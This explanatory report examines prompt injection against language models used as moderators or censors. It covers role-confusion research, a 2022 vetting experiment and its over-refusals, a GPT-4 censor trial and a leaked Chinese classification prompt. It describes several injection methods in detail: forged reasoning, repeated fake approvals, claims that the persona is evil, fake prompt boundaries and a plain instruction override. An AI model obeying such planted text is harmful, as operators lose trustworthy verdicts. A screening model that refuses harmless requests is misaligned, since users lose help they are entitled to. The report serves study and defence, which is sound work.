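# Prompt injection against language models used for censorship

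## How a language model screens text, and why it can mistake text for instructions

Prompt injection is the practice of placing instructions in a text that a language model is only meant to read, so that the model follows them. A language model is a program, like the one behind ChatGPT, that produces text by predicting one small piece at a time. Companies and governments have begun to use language models as moderators or censors. The model reads a post, an article or an application and decides whether it breaks a rule, in some cases a rule about political content. This report calls a language model used this way a *censor model*, whether the rule forbids fraud or criticism of a government.

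A language model may approve a post that contains a line telling moderators to approve it, whereas a human moderator would probably examine the post more closely. The crudest attempt of this kind is an *instruction override*, text that tells the model to disregard its earlier instructions. Whether it works depends heavily on the system the operator has built around the model.

### The parts of a censor model

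Before an election, a small town might forbid campaigning on the website where residents post notices. To enforce the rule with a language model, the site's operator writes a *policy prompt*, which tells the model what to look for and how to answer. It might read: "You check notices for a town website. Block any notice that asks people to vote for or against a candidate. Allow everything else. Answer with one word, ALLOW or BLOCK." A resident then submits a notice saying that the lantern parade starts at six and that everyone should vote for Ana Ruiz, who will mend the bridge. Software attaches the notice to the prompt, and the model returns BLOCK as its *verdict*, or decision on that text.

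The model only gives a verdict. Other software acts on it, perhaps by hiding the notice or by putting it in a queue for a town clerk who can overrule the model. A wrong verdict does much less harm when there is a clerk, provided the clerk also sees some of the notices that the model let through.

Policy prompts in published research have the same structure. In *Policy-as-Prompt*, a paper from the music service Spotify, Palla, Redondo García and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, a list of categories such as hate, self-harm and sexual content, each with a description, and told it to sort "user input" into one of them. They also restricted the model's output to a category from the list. One category was "jailbreak", the general name for any input that makes a model break the rules set for it, including by prompt injection. An attempt to subvert a model therefore counted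 as a violation in itself.

An older kind of filter, the keyword list, compares strings of characters. If the town put "vote" on its list, the list would catch the Ruiz notice and also an invitation to vote for the best pumpkin. The pumpkin notice would be a *false positive*, a text flagged although it does not break the rule. Palla and colleagues note that small alterations of a word were enough to get past such lists. But the text being screened cannot give a keyword list instructions. The operator can only set which strings it matches, and the filter would compare a sentence ordering it to stop filtering against those strings like any other text.

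A classifier trained on labelled examples can do better on pumpkins. People label a large number of notices as campaigning or not campaigning, and training adjusts the classifier's internal numbers, its weights, until its output matches their labels. The operator cannot then give it instructions in words. A new rule requires new labels and another round of training, and Palla and colleagues observe that relabelling old data is often impractical. An author can still evade the classifier with phrasing unlike anything in the examples. But a *label-only classifier*, a model trained to return a category or score and no free text, has no obvious way to follow an order in the text.

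With a language model and a policy prompt, the operator can ask for anything that a sentence can express. If the town decides to permit candidates' names and forbid insults, somebody edits one line. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (Neumann, Turk and colleagues, 2026) calls this arrangement "policy-as-prompt" and attributes its appeal to the convenience of changing a sentence instead of retraining a model. But the model takes its instructions in ordinary prose, and the texts it screens are also ordinary prose, so it can mistake one for the other.

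The wording of a policy can also affect a language model's verdicts when nobody is attacking the model. Palla and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini judge 2,115 playlist requests, which they had labelled with moderators from a music platform, against the same policy written in several styles. The model was most accurate when the policy had sections and bullet points, and least accurate when it was verbose. Two other versions, one with altered punctuation and one with tighter phrasing, had nearly the same average accuracy (0.7890 and 0.7897) but produced different verdicts on some requests. The researchers wrote these prompts for the study and say that they do not represent production systems. GPT-4o-mini is also an old, small model, so the accuracy figures matter less than the instability. If a change of punctuation in the policy can change a verdict, the words of the post being screened can probably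 influence it too.

### One sequence of tokens

Before a model processes text, software splits the text into a sequence of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. The policy prompt and the submitted notice go into the same sequence, one after the other, and the model has no separate input for instructions.

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes how current systems use tags to divide the text sequence into roles. There are separate roles for the operator's instructions (the "system" role), the user's messages, the model's private reasoning, its answers, and material fetched by a tool, such as a web page. The operator's instructions outrank the user's, and the model should treat fetched material as information, not as commands. But the tags are themselves part of the sequence, and the model has to learn in training how much weight to give them.

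Suppose the person who wrote the parade notice adds a closing sentence addressed to the model, claiming that the town has lifted the rule for today and asking for the answer ALLOW. The model processes the whole sequence and then calculates how probable each possible next token is. The policy's sentence about candidates, together with the plea for Ana Ruiz, raises the probability of BLOCK, while the added sentence raises the probability of ALLOW. No earlier stage removes the added sentence for lack of authority. If training has made the model discount instructions within the text it is screening strongly enough, BLOCK remains more probable. Otherwise the model answers ALLOW, and the website's software accepts this as a valid verdict and publishes the notice.

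The role in which an operator places the notice may affect whether the model mistakes it for instructions. Ye and colleagues point out that training teaches models to treat text in the user role as commands to follow and tool output as information. An operator using an ordinary chatbot would naturally put the policy in the system role and paste each notice in as the user's message, where the model has learned to expect commands.

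### Role confusion

If models consistently relied on the tags, the added sentence would fail however the author phrased it. Ye and colleagues tested whether they do, first by attacking the models and then by examining their internals.

The researchers tested the attacks on six OpenAI models, using StrongREJECT, a standard set of 313 harmful requests. The models complied in 0 to 4 percent of cases when the requests were made plainly or with well-known jailbreaks. The researchers then added a forged passage in the style of the model's own private reasoning, which concluded that the request was acceptable. The *attack success rate* is the share of attempts in which the attacker gets the output he wants, which is a harmful answer in these tests and would be a particular verdict from a censor model. With the forged passage, this rate rose above 80 percent for three of the models and to between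 17 and 52 percent for the three in the GPT-5 family. The quality of the forged argument made almost no difference, as absurd justifications succeeded 60 percent of the time and plausible ones 63 percent.

The style of the forgeries greatly affected how often the attacks succeeded. The researchers had another language model rephrase each forgery to keep its argument but remove phrases typical of the target's reasoning. The average attack success rate fell from 61 percent to 10 percent. Both versions appeared under the same low-ranking tag, so the tag cannot explain the difference.

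The researchers trained *probes*, simple classifiers that use a model's internal activity at a given token to estimate which role the model has assigned to it. In real conversations tags and style always go together, so a probe trained on them could learn either. The researchers therefore trained the probes on ordinary web text, wrapping the same passages in each of the five tags in turn so that only the tag differed. They then ran the probes on a conversation about gardening. For the passages of model reasoning, the probes' average estimate of the probability that the model had assigned the reasoning role was 85 percent with correct tags, 83 percent with all tags removed, and 85 percent with the whole conversation under the user tag.

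The result most relevant to a censor model came from a wider test of four models, in which text written like a user's message was tagged as tool output. The probes still gave it a 76 to 88 percent probability of being user text. Ye and colleagues call this *role confusion*. The model judges where text came from largely by how it sounds, so text that sounds like a higher-ranking source gains that source's authority. This confusion also predicted whether attacks succeeded. In 1,000 attempts to make a software agent send out a private file, the command stayed the same while the words around it varied, including plain statements about who was speaking. The attempts succeeded 2 percent of the time when the probes rated the command least user-like, and 70 percent of the time when they rated it most user-like.

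The probes registered text less strongly as system text the later it appeared in the sequence, and inserting extra system tags did not help. Ye and colleagues suggest that this explains an earlier finding that operators' instructions lose priority as they get longer. Rules added to the end of a long policy prompt may therefore have less effect, though the study did not measure this on a moderation task.

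The paper did not test any moderation task. Its attacks tried to elicit harmful answers or steal files, its probes ran on four models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, and forged reasoning is more sophisticated than a bare order to ignore the rules. One of its results favours the defender. When the researchers hid a standard injection in a web page, using a fake user command without forged reasoning, the attack succeeded in 0 to 2 percent of trials on most of the models; the exception was the small gpt-oss-20b, at 26 percent. Ye and colleagues attribute such resistance to memorised attack patterns, since attackers who adapt their wording still succeed against models with near-perfect benchmark scores. That explanation seems plausible, and it implies that a familiar instruction override is probably one of the least effective attacks on a recent model.

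The experiments show that the tested models fail to separate privileged text from untrusted text, but the paper leaves open whether a different design or training could fix this. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes often about prompt injection, goes a little further than the evidence when he takes the paper as confirmation that models cannot separate the two (Willison, 2026).

### What an author can try for

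An attacker may want a changed verdict or may want the rules themselves. These are separate aims with different requirements.

An attacker needs to change only one word of the model's output to change its verdict. Restricting the model to a fixed list of answers, as Palla and colleagues did, does not prevent this, because the word the attacker wants is on the list. The attacker may write the injection by hand or use an *optimised injection*, which an automated search finds by testing variants against a model. The search requires access to the target model or a similar one.

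Disclosing the policy prompt requires more room in the *output channel*, the part of the censor model's answer that the writer of the text can see. On the town website, a writer sees only whether a notice has appeared, and a model that answers in one word could not recite its instructions even if an injection succeeded. If the model also wrote a reason for each verdict and the website forwarded it to the writer, a request for the rules planted in a notice might be answered. Such explanations are fairly common. Neumann and colleagues, for example, mention gpt-oss-safeguard, a moderation model from OpenAI that reasons over a developer's written policy and returns a label with an explanation. The explanation goes to the developer, who decides whether to pass it on.

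Disclosure can also help an author get text past the filter, since an author who knows the exact rule can write around it without commanding the model. Neumann and colleagues report that some moderators prefer to keep their instructions private for this reason. People under the rule may also want to read it to find out what they are not allowed to say.

An attacker controls different text depending on whether a censor model screens people's posts or a chatbot's output, so a successful attack in one setting is weak evidence about the other. When the model screens posts, the person posting controls everything it reads except the policy. Other censor models check a chatbot's output before the user sees it. Meta's Llama Guard, for example, takes a list of safety categories as input and labels text "safe" or "unsafe". Here the user does not write the text under review. To plant an instruction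 in it, the user must first get the chatbot to include the instruction in its answer, which means overcoming any training the chatbot has against doing so. However, the user sees at once whether the answer appears and can soon try again. Some Chinese chatbots have keyword filters at this stage, which do not follow instructions in the text.

### The limits of moderation by prompt

Neumann and colleagues argue that giving a general-purpose model a written policy cannot guarantee how it will behave. Injection is one reason. Another is what they call the prompt stack, in which the model developer's instructions take priority over those of the company building on the model, and the company's take priority over the end user's. The town's rule about campaigning is just one instruction somewhere in the middle of this stack, so it takes effect only as far as it agrees with higher-priority instructions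 that the town did not write and may never have seen. In principle, the same ranking should protect the rule from the notice being screened, which ranks below it, but role confusion is a reason to doubt that it always will.

This short position paper has no experiment of its own and relies on earlier research on prompt injection. Its more distinctive argument concerns human moderators, who have traditionally discussed hard cases, heard appeals and revised the rules as a community's language shifted. Under policy-as-prompt, someone condenses the results of that work into a prompt and may start rewording the rules to suit what the model handles correctly. Volunteers who no longer apply the rules gradually lose the knowledge that went into them. Neumann and colleagues conclude that language models should only assist or supplement human decisions, because a model cannot be held accountable for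 its decisions. They also want operators to test how changes to a prompt alter verdicts, and to give the affected communities disclosure and a means of appeal.

Palla and colleagues worry about accountability because it is hard to tell whether a wrong verdict comes from the policy's wording, the model's interpretation of it, or some interaction between the two. They propose that operators keep a dated record of every change to a prompt, with the reason for it. With injection, the post itself can cause a wrong verdict, so an investigator would also need the submitted text as the model received it.

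### What the platforms disclose

Neumann and colleagues write that language models are not yet widely used to moderate content on their own, because of cost, bias and weaker performance outside English. Reporting on Meta suggests this is changing quickly. In *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), heise online, citing the Financial Times, reported that language models had already replaced half of all requests for human review at the company, and that Meta expected AI to handle nine in ten moderation tasks for certain types of content by the end of 2026.

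Meta's own documents describe a more gradual change. In *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), the company said that in one test, large language models had spotted accounts impersonating celebrities better than both its existing automation and its human reviewers. It said it would move to such models over the next few years, with less human review. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), it was beginning to deploy "more advanced AI systems" by March 2026. Bloomberg reported in *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) that the new tools were based on large language models. Meta (2026) announced at the same time that it would rely less on outside contractors.

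Meta's fullest account of who decides what is *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026). Staff write the policies, train and evaluate the models, and make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts. Before a system makes real decisions, Meta compares the system's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers. Meta does not name a model or show a policy prompt on that page. It also does not explain whether the systems follow a written policy when they make each decision or learned the policy in training. An outsider would most need to know this to judge whether an instruction in a post could influence the systems.

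Few results have been published, either. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) credits language models with a fall in the prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Facebook, from 0.10–0.11 percent at the end of 2025 to 0.07–0.08 percent in the second quarter of 2026. However, Meta had said in March that it would start using AI to measure prevalence too, so the two figures may have been measured differently. The same report puts precision, the share of removals that were correct, at about 91 percent on Facebook and 92 percent on Instagram, so roughly one removal in eleven or twelve was a false positive. These precision figures cover all of Meta's enforcement, and the report gives no separate figure for language models.

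TikTok told advertisers in its *Q3 2025 Quarterly Safety Report* (2025) that it was "piloting the use of large language models" alongside its human staff and existing automation to make moderation faster and more accurate.

Meta mostly describes using AI against scams, impersonation and sexual content. The evidence about political posts comes from outside the official documents. In November 2026 Meta employees told the Guardian that the AI systems misread context, especially in languages other than English, and took down posts that should have stayed. According to Harrison Dupré's *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (2026), Meta replied that claims of enforcement by political affiliation were baseless and that its latest systems made 13 percent fewer mistakes than humans while finding 10 percent more violations. Infobae's *Empleados de Meta advierten que la IA borra publicaciones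 por error* (2026) points out that those numbers come from internal tests without independent verification. Meta did not specify in its reply what counted as a mistake. Infobae also cites a monitoring group, Repro Uncensored, which recorded 514 incidents of suspected censorship on Meta's platforms in the first half of 2026, with the warning that the count does not prove that each decision was wrong or that AI made it.

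According to Arab48's *موظفون في "ميتا" يحذّرون من توسّع حذف المحتوى السياسي بالذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026), Meta employees described the company's moderation as a combination of large language models and older algorithms that filter and classify content. In such a system, a prompt injection might get a post past the language model, but the post could still be caught by a filter that cannot take instructions.

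## Two early trials of a chatbot as censor

Researchers described language models as possible political censors before ChatGPT existed. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021), a survey, illustrates the risk with an invented exchange in which a user asks a model to flag any criticism of the government in a text, and the model does so. The survey classes this as an "anticipated risk" and reports no test of it. It argues that sifting the data governments collect used to take millions of human analysts, while a language model could learn to pick out political dissent from a few samples. The survey's pages on censorship do not discuss dissenters who write text aimed at the model.

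Two informal trials followed, one with ChatGPT in December 2022 and one with GPT-4 in 2023. Nobody measured an attack success rate in either trial, and OpenAI has since replaced both models several times. The first trial is still worth studying because readers publicly attacked the censor model and its designers responded.

### ChatGPT as a gatekeeper, December 2022

Users got past ChatGPT's safeguards on the day OpenAI released it, mostly by asking forbidden questions indirectly, for instance by asking what a character in a story would say. OpenAI seemed to be responding mainly by moderating the chatbot's output. Within a week, Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman (2022) proposed checking the input as well, in *Using GPT-Eliezer against ChatGPT Jailbreaking*. A separate language model would first read each prompt and answer "yes" or "no" to passing it on to the chatbot. If it answered "no",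 the user would get an error message.

Armstrong and Gorman, co-founders of the company Aligned AI, used ChatGPT itself as the second model. At the time, it ran on a model from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 series. In their policy prompt, they gave it the persona of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for his pessimism about AI safety, and told it that malicious hackers had written some of the prompts it would see. They instructed it to answer yes or no and then explain its thinking step by step.

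The censor model rejected seven of the nine prompts shown in the post, including a request for a poem about breaking into a house, a story in which an oracle recites a drug recipe, and several scenes about an AI with secret plans. It allowed a question about the time of day and a version of one scene from which Armstrong and Gorman had removed every hint of bad intent. They wrote that in their tests so far the method "eliminates jailbreaking", which was a strong claim for so few prompts. But they also put the probability that somebody would break this exact approach within a week at 95 percent, and asked readers to try.

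One reader, the AI safety researcher Beth Barnes, submitted a text with a forged ending. After it, she copied the question that closed the policy prompt, added an approving answer in Yudkowsky's name, and repeated the pair many times. A language model continues whatever text it receives, and after so many approvals the most natural continuation was another one.

Gorman replied that the verdict was correct because ChatGPT produced nothing dangerous when given the same text. Barnes then wrote an injection disguised as a routine check of the vetting system, with a warning that unfiltered prompts would go through unless the answer was yes. The censor model approved it, and GPT produced violent advice when given the same text directly.

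Gorman's objection matters less for political posts. An attacker who wants a chatbot's help has to use one text both to fool the censor model and to get the chatbot to comply. Someone posting criticism of a government only has to get past the censor model, because the next readers are people. But those people also see the injection. A post with a dozen forged approvals in the middle looks odd, and a human moderator who sees it will know the author was trying to trick the filter.

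Most of the other successful attacks were also written to look like part of the vetting procedure, or like facts about the model doing the vetting. In one, the attacker claimed that the model's first judgement was always wrong, so it should give the opposite answer. In another, the attacker wrote that the persona was secretly evil and would invent plausible excuses for approving dangerous prompts, and the model approved the prompt with an excuse. A third seemed to end after a harmless question about the distance between two cities, but then continued. In one case the model answered "yes" but gave an explanation that amounted to a refusal. The reader who posted it pointed out that software checking only the first word would let the prompt through.

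When a reader called mjr simply told the model to disregard its instructions and approve, the model classified the attempt as manipulation and did not approve. So the crudest injection could already fail in 2022, at least against a model whose policy prompt warned about hackers. The successful attacks were not very reliable either. One reader repeated another's attack three times and got a rejection each time. Since readers mostly posted what had worked, the thread is good evidence of which weaknesses existed, but not of how often an attacker could exploit them.

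### The cost of suspicion

A censor model can also resist attacks by refusing nearly everything. The vetting model rejected all four harmless requests from a reader with the username Unnamed, including one for *Beowulf* as a television theme song and one for birthday ideas for a ten-year-old. Another reader remarked that the real Yudkowsky would presumably not allow anyone to send any message to a superintelligent AI, so the model might be portraying him accurately.

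Julian Bradshaw replaced Yudkowsky's name in the prompt with "an AI researcher" and stopped asking for an explanation. His version still rejected all the malicious examples, both the post's and his own, and it allowed the handful of safe requests he tried, such as one for a poem about a daffodil. Palla and colleagues later found the same sensitivity to wording in moderation prompts that nobody was attacking. This sensitivity makes the seven rejections in the original post weak evidence of skill at spotting malicious prompts, since a model that turns down birthday ideas would probably have turned down most of those prompts anyway.

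Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, pointed out that the policy prompt asked for the verdict before the reasoning. A language model produces its output in order, so the explanation could not affect a verdict it had already given. Miles expected better results if the reasoning came first. Armstrong agreed. The explanations in the post, some of them quite impressive, are therefore justifications after the fact. A censor model that answers with one word has the same limitation unless it reasons before it answers.

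### Keeping the prompt apart from the instructions

Armstrong and Gorman had foreseen the main weakness. They wrote in a footnote to the post that the first precaution in any real system would be to make sure the model could not confuse the user's text with the text that gave it its goal. After the counterexamples came in, they added a note at the top comparing them to SQL injection, an old attack in which a person types a command into a form that expects something like a name, and the database executes it. They conceded that such attacks "do work here" but thought it should ultimately be possible to avoid them.

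Armstrong's preferred remedy was to retrain the model so that it could not mistake a user's prompt for instructions. As a stopgap, he suggested putting a random string of characters before and after each prompt and telling the model to assess everything in between without obeying it. The string would be new each time so that an attacker could not guess it and fake the end of the prompt.

Barnes doubted that the stopgap would work. She noted that OpenAI had presumably trained ChatGPT to tell the user's text from its own, yet people could still break that separation. She thought that an attacker who knew the rough format could use a long enough prompt to make the model ignore the random strings, and she suggested limiting prompt length. Readers' experiments had mixed results. Bradshaw put a greater-than sign in front of every line of the text under review, and the attack with the two cities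 stopped working. The attack that called the persona evil also failed at first, until its author rewrote it to announce a new beginning and end of the prompt inside the marked lines.

That rewritten attack worked without guessing any secret string. It added a later statement of where the prompt began, and the model followed it. This closely matches the role confusion that Ye and colleagues measured in 2026. A random string prevents an exact forgery, but the model still has to learn to treat the string as a boundary. Vladimir Nesov, another reader, argued that the design was bound to fail as long as untrusted text and instructions shared one input, and wanted separate channels for them.

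A reader pointed out that OpenAI already had a different sort of filter, a separate moderation model to which ChatGPT sent each prompt before answering. Gorman replied that this model had failed very often in the days since the release, and wondered whether that was because it did not work from a written prompt. No one in the thread settled the question. Another reader asked whether one could work out a moderation model's instructions from which prompts it rejected and how quickly, without getting the model to recite them.

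*Defense Against the Dark Prompts* (2025), which cites both the post and its code, uses prompt evaluation, a later form of this vetting, to defend against "Best-of-N" jailbreaking, in which the attacker tries many variations of a request until one succeeds.

### GPT-4 as a Tsarist censor, 2023

In the summer of 2023 Ethan Edwards, then in a training programme for AI safety researchers, tested GPT-4 as a political censor. He told it to play a censor in Tsarist Russia and gave it passages from Nikolay Chernyshevsky's novel *What Is to Be Done?* (1863). Chernyshevsky wrote the book while he was a political prisoner. Both the prison's censor and the censor for publications let it through, and it inspired a generation of revolutionaries, including Lenin.

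GPT-4 found nothing wrong with a passage about the protagonist's struggle. It flagged as potentially subversive another passage about a commune of seamstresses, which many readers had taken as a model. Edwards also gave about half of the novel to Claude, an Anthropic model that could take in much longer texts, and asked for the sort of report a censor might send to his superior. Claude wrote the report in a few seconds, and Edwards judged it probably better than what the Russian state produced at the time.

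This is a weak test of accuracy because it has only two passages, with no agreed answer for either. Edwards himself expected such a simple prompt to flag far too much. The choice of novel may also have helped GPT-4. Its training data very probably included *What Is to Be Done?* and much commentary on the novel's influence, so its answer may have reflected the seamstresses' reputation as much as the passage itself. A new novel by an unknown dissident would have been a harder test.

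The trial has no bearing on prompt injection, because Chernyshevsky wrote to get past bored or careless men and nothing in the book addresses a machine. But it does suggest what an author of political texts would face. A keyword list would find little to match in a description of women sharing the profits of a sewing workshop, while GPT-4 could connect the scene with the politics behind it. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a review of open research problems, cites Edwards on this potential and describes existing state censorship as often crude and easy to escape. Edwards thought the great weakness of automatic censorship on Chinese platforms was novelty. It could suppress a scandal once officials had identified it, but new scandals regularly spread before anyone had configured the filters to catch them.

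### What the reading costs

To compare costs, Edwards used 120,000 words, his rough estimate of the daily output of the *New York Times*. A fast reader, at 300 words a minute, would need over six hours just to read it. Edwards estimated that processing the same text would cost $7.20 with GPT-4 and $0.36 with the cheaper model behind ChatGPT.

He expected prices to fall, and they have. The day's newspaper, at 120,000 words, comes to about 160,000 tokens by the usual rule of thumb for English. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Flagship models* listed GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 per million input tokens and GPT-6.2 Sol at $2, so the newspaper would cost $1.28 with Astra and 32 cents with Sol. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents Astra as the model for the hardest projects and Sol as the one for everyday work. OpenAI's cheapest model, GPT-6 Luna, costs 10 cents per million input tokens, or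 less than two cents for the newspaper. That rate is half of what GPT-5.6 Luna cost from July 30, 2026, according to OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT-5.6*.

These costs are only for reading one long text. On a social network the texts are short, and the model has to process the policy prompt again for each one. One of Edwards's readers thought the expense would probably be prohibitive at that scale, certainly for companies, though perhaps not for governments.

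Suppose a platform receives 10 million posts a day, averaging 30 words, or about 40 tokens. Suppose also that the policy prompt is 2,000 tokens long, charged at OpenAI's lower rate for repeated input, and that each verdict takes five tokens of output. The last column of the table adds 200 tokens of reasoning before each verdict, charged as output.

| Model | One day's newspaper, reading only | 10 million posts, verdict only | 10 million posts, reasoning first |
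| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.016 | $265 | $1,265 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $0.32 | $3,300 | $23,300 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $1.28 | $13,200 | $93,200 |

People reading at Edwards's pace would need almost 16,700 hours for the same posts, a day's work for about 2,100 readers without breaks. Even at two dollars an hour, they would cost more than $33,000. The cheapest model does the job for less than a hundredth of that, so the reader's doubt about scale no longer holds. A government searching old messages under a new rule could pay even less, since OpenAI takes 40 percent off for requests that can wait up to eight hours. A Chinese or Russian ministry is unlikely to send its citizens' posts to an American company, and running a model on its own machines would cost a different amount, but the model would still be much cheaper than human readers even if the estimate were far off.

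For security, Miles recommended having the model reason before giving its verdict, but this multiplies the cost by about five for Luna and seven for the other two. An operator who wants to save money will choose a small model and ask for a verdict without reasoning. In the tests by Ye and colleagues, a standard injection in a web page succeeded most often against the smallest model. That is only one model, but it suggests that the cheapest censor may also be among the easiest to manipulate.

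Having people check the flags also adds to the cost. Rereading the flagged posts takes about 21 people a day if the model flags one post in a hundred, and more than 200 if it flags one in ten. An operator can avoid that expense by letting false positives stand, which Edwards thought an authoritarian government would be happy to do.

### Whether a censor has to be accurate

Edwards argued that censorship "does not actually have to be accurate to work". The old censors could never read everything, so they relied on fear. Nobody knew exactly what was forbidden, so people avoided anything that came close. If a language model blocks many innocent posts, people complain but learn to avoid triggering it, which on his account is what the regime wanted. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* describes the same mechanism as a "chilling effect", in which people who expect surveillance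 censor themselves.

The argument works best where a wrong verdict doesn't harm the operator but may seriously harm the author. A commercial chatbot that refuses to help with a birthday party loses customers, which is why readers of the 2022 post thought its filter impractical. A state whose citizens have nowhere else to go can tolerate far more false positives. But a false positive frightens people only if it may have further consequences. If the post is simply blocked, the author loses a minute and can try other words, learning a little about the rule with each attempt.

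Fear also changes the value of a successful injection. An author only has to fool the model if posts are anonymous and nobody looks at them again. But if accounts carry real names and officials search the archive later, he has published forbidden criticism along with written proof that he meant to deceive the censor. Many people would not risk that, even if they knew the trick usually worked. A censor model can therefore deter people even if it is quite easy to fool, provided that someone has the power to punish them.

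Edwards acknowledged a limit to his argument, which was that people who couldn't complain to their friends about a government office because of a filter might give up on politics, or might move the conversation to channels that are harder to watch and more dangerous to the state. He also recalled regimes that had silenced their populations and then collapsed at the first sign of weakness, because people had kept quiet without consenting to their rule.

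Some of his readers thought he had chosen the wrong tool. One held that deletion was old-fashioned, and that a modern government would do better to discuss a forbidden event openly and teach people to mock those who believe in it. Another answered that propaganda is often weak without censorship, and gave the example of Brazil's Car Wash corruption scandal, in which officials played down the allegations while journalists kept investigating financial records. A third objected more directly to the claim about accuracy, arguing that the most durable regime knows precisely what threatens it and uses censorship and violence only against that. In this reader's view, blocking harmless grumbling wastes effort and hides from the rulers what people are angry about. That seems right for a government that wants information as well as quiet. Such a government would have reason to care about both false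 positives and injections.

Officials do sometimes accept an inaccurate censor, and another reader gave an example from the United States. To comply with a state law, the school district of Mason City, Iowa, asked ChatGPT whether particular books contained a description of a sex act, and removed a book from its libraries if the answer was yes. Edwards looked into it and found that the district had apparently supplied only the titles, so an author could not have protected a book by putting an injection in its text. He thought this was a poor way to judge a book, but a sign that bureaucracies like to hand decisions to an opaque authority whether or not it is any good.

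### The call for ways to fool the censor

Edwards expected governments to use language models like this and saw no real way to prevent it. A leaked Chinese prompt has since given that expectation some support. To mitigate the problem, he proposed researching techniques that consistently fool language models and are hard to patch, but warned that these might have other effects.

The comments on the 2022 trial are a small sample of such research, and they show how difficult it is to find an attack that is hard to patch. Readers published working attacks, and Bradshaw blocked one by adding a character to the start of each line. A censor can read the same forum, so a technique that stays secret lasts longer, but it helps fewer people. Armstrong and Gorman also expected stronger models to detect more attacks, and later controlled tests provide evidence on how far that has happened. A weakness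 in the design, such as putting instructions and untrusted text in the same input, should last longer than any particular attack wording, because removing it takes more than a new line in the policy prompt.

Defeating censor models can also have serious harmful effects. Armstrong and Gorman built theirs to stop people from extracting drug recipes and burglary plans. The injections that defeated it contained nothing specific to those topics or to a tyrant's censor. A reliable method of getting a dissident's essay approved would probably also get a fraudulent advertisement past an ordinary website's filter.

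## The leaked Chinese prompt for sorting articles

A policy prompt that became public in March 2025 apparently came from a working system, unlike the instructions Edwards wrote for his Tsarist censor. It contains instructions in Chinese for a language model to sort news articles by subject, with priority for politics, social problems and the military. Nobody has established who built the system or who the client was.

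### A database left open

The security researcher who publishes as NetAskari found the prompt in a database on a server belonging to Baidu, which runs one of China's largest search engines. The database used Elasticsearch, a common program for storing and searching text. According to TechNadu's *Advanced Chinese AI Censorship System Exposed by Dataset Leaked Online*, the database was unsecured.

Global Voices, an international network of bloggers and journalists, reports that the leaked dataset is 300 GB and contains 133,000 entries. The latest entries date from December 2024, according to AIChief's *Leaked Data Unveils China's Advanced AI Censorship System*. The China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media and censorship, found the same end date in a small portion of the data, where the articles dated from roughly February to December 2024.

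The database seems too large for the number of entries. The figures work out to about 2.3 megabytes per entry, enough for some 750,000 Chinese characters of plain text, or a very long novel. Either the database held a lot besides the articles, such as images or web page code, or the count covers only part of it. The China Media Project's sample may therefore not be typical of the rest.

Baidu sells cloud services, so the data on its server could belong to a customer. TechNadu says it is unclear whether Baidu or other technology companies were involved. The China Media Project says it could not confirm Baidu as the source, yet it also refers to "Baidu's dataset" and takes the data as a strong sign that Baidu is automating the work of human reviewers, although the server's location is weak evidence for that.

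### What the prompt asks for

Each article came with the same instruction, which gives the model the role of "a meticulous and serious data annotator for public sentiment management" and tells it to analyse the article fully and categorise it. The stated purpose is to filter information for public opinion monitoring services. Including this purpose may help the model label ambiguous articles. For example, a report of a factory fire could be business news or an emergency, and a monitoring service would presumably want it under emergencies.

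The prompt describes 38 categories, including ordinary ones like culture and sports, and marks three of them as "highest priority". The China Media Project found articles like these in the data:

| Highest-priority category | What is known of its description | Articles in the data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Military | Information related to the military field | A piece calling the region around North Korea a "powder keg"; a bulletin about goodwill between Indian and Chinese soldiers |
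| Social developments | Social problems, "livelihood contradictions" and emergencies | A doctor imprisoned for fraudulent diagnoses; advice for families of people whom the Shanghai police had detained without charge |
| Current affairs | Taiwan's political situation, the only explicit example in any of the 38 categories | A piece arguing that the United States was reconsidering its use of Taiwan against China |

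The labels record what an article is about, not whether it is accurate or criticises the government. The bulletin about Indian and Chinese soldiers belonged in a priority category even though it was part of a state media campaign. The articles on North Korea and Taiwan have since disappeared from the web, but no published source connects their deletion with the labels.

No fixed set of keywords identifies articles about "social problems", but a language model can classify advice on a relative's detention as one. The categories overlap, and articles about officials sentenced for corruption appeared under both social developments and current affairs. This probably made little difference to the operator, since both categories have the highest priority.

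The model returns its answer in JSON, a text format that labels each value with a name so that other software can read it. The China Media Project pasted the prompt and a news article into Chinese chatbots, including Baidu's Ernie Bot and DeepSeek. They responded in JSON with one of the listed categories. So the prompt works on general-purpose models, and its author would not have needed to train a special one. This was only a demonstration, and the China Media Project did not report how many articles it tried or how often the labels were right. It also did not plant instructions in any of the articles.

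There is also some evidence that the operator had run the prompt. A screenshot that TechNadu reproduces from the journalist Charles Rollet shows references to prompt tokens and language models in the data. Those references would be odd if no model had processed the articles, but they don't show how many articles it processed or what happened to the labels afterwards.

### Censorship, monitoring or training data

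TechCrunch, an American technology news site, presented the discovery as a censorship system. Xiao Qiang, who studies Chinese censorship at the University of California, Berkeley, saw "clear evidence" that the Chinese government or its affiliates wanted to automate repression, according to AIChief. Global Voices quotes him as saying that a model trained on such instructions would "significantly improve the efficiency and granularity" of state control over information. That claim is about what such a model could do, and it would be true even if this dataset had never led to a deletion.

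Michael Caster of Article 19, an organisation that campaigns for free expression, pointed to the phrase "public opinion work" in the data. According to TechNadu, he said the phrase is commonly associated with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, and fits the government's aim of monitoring and manipulating online discussion. But the China Media Project could not find any regulation from the agency that used the three priority categories. It left open whether Baidu had devised them or the state had required them.

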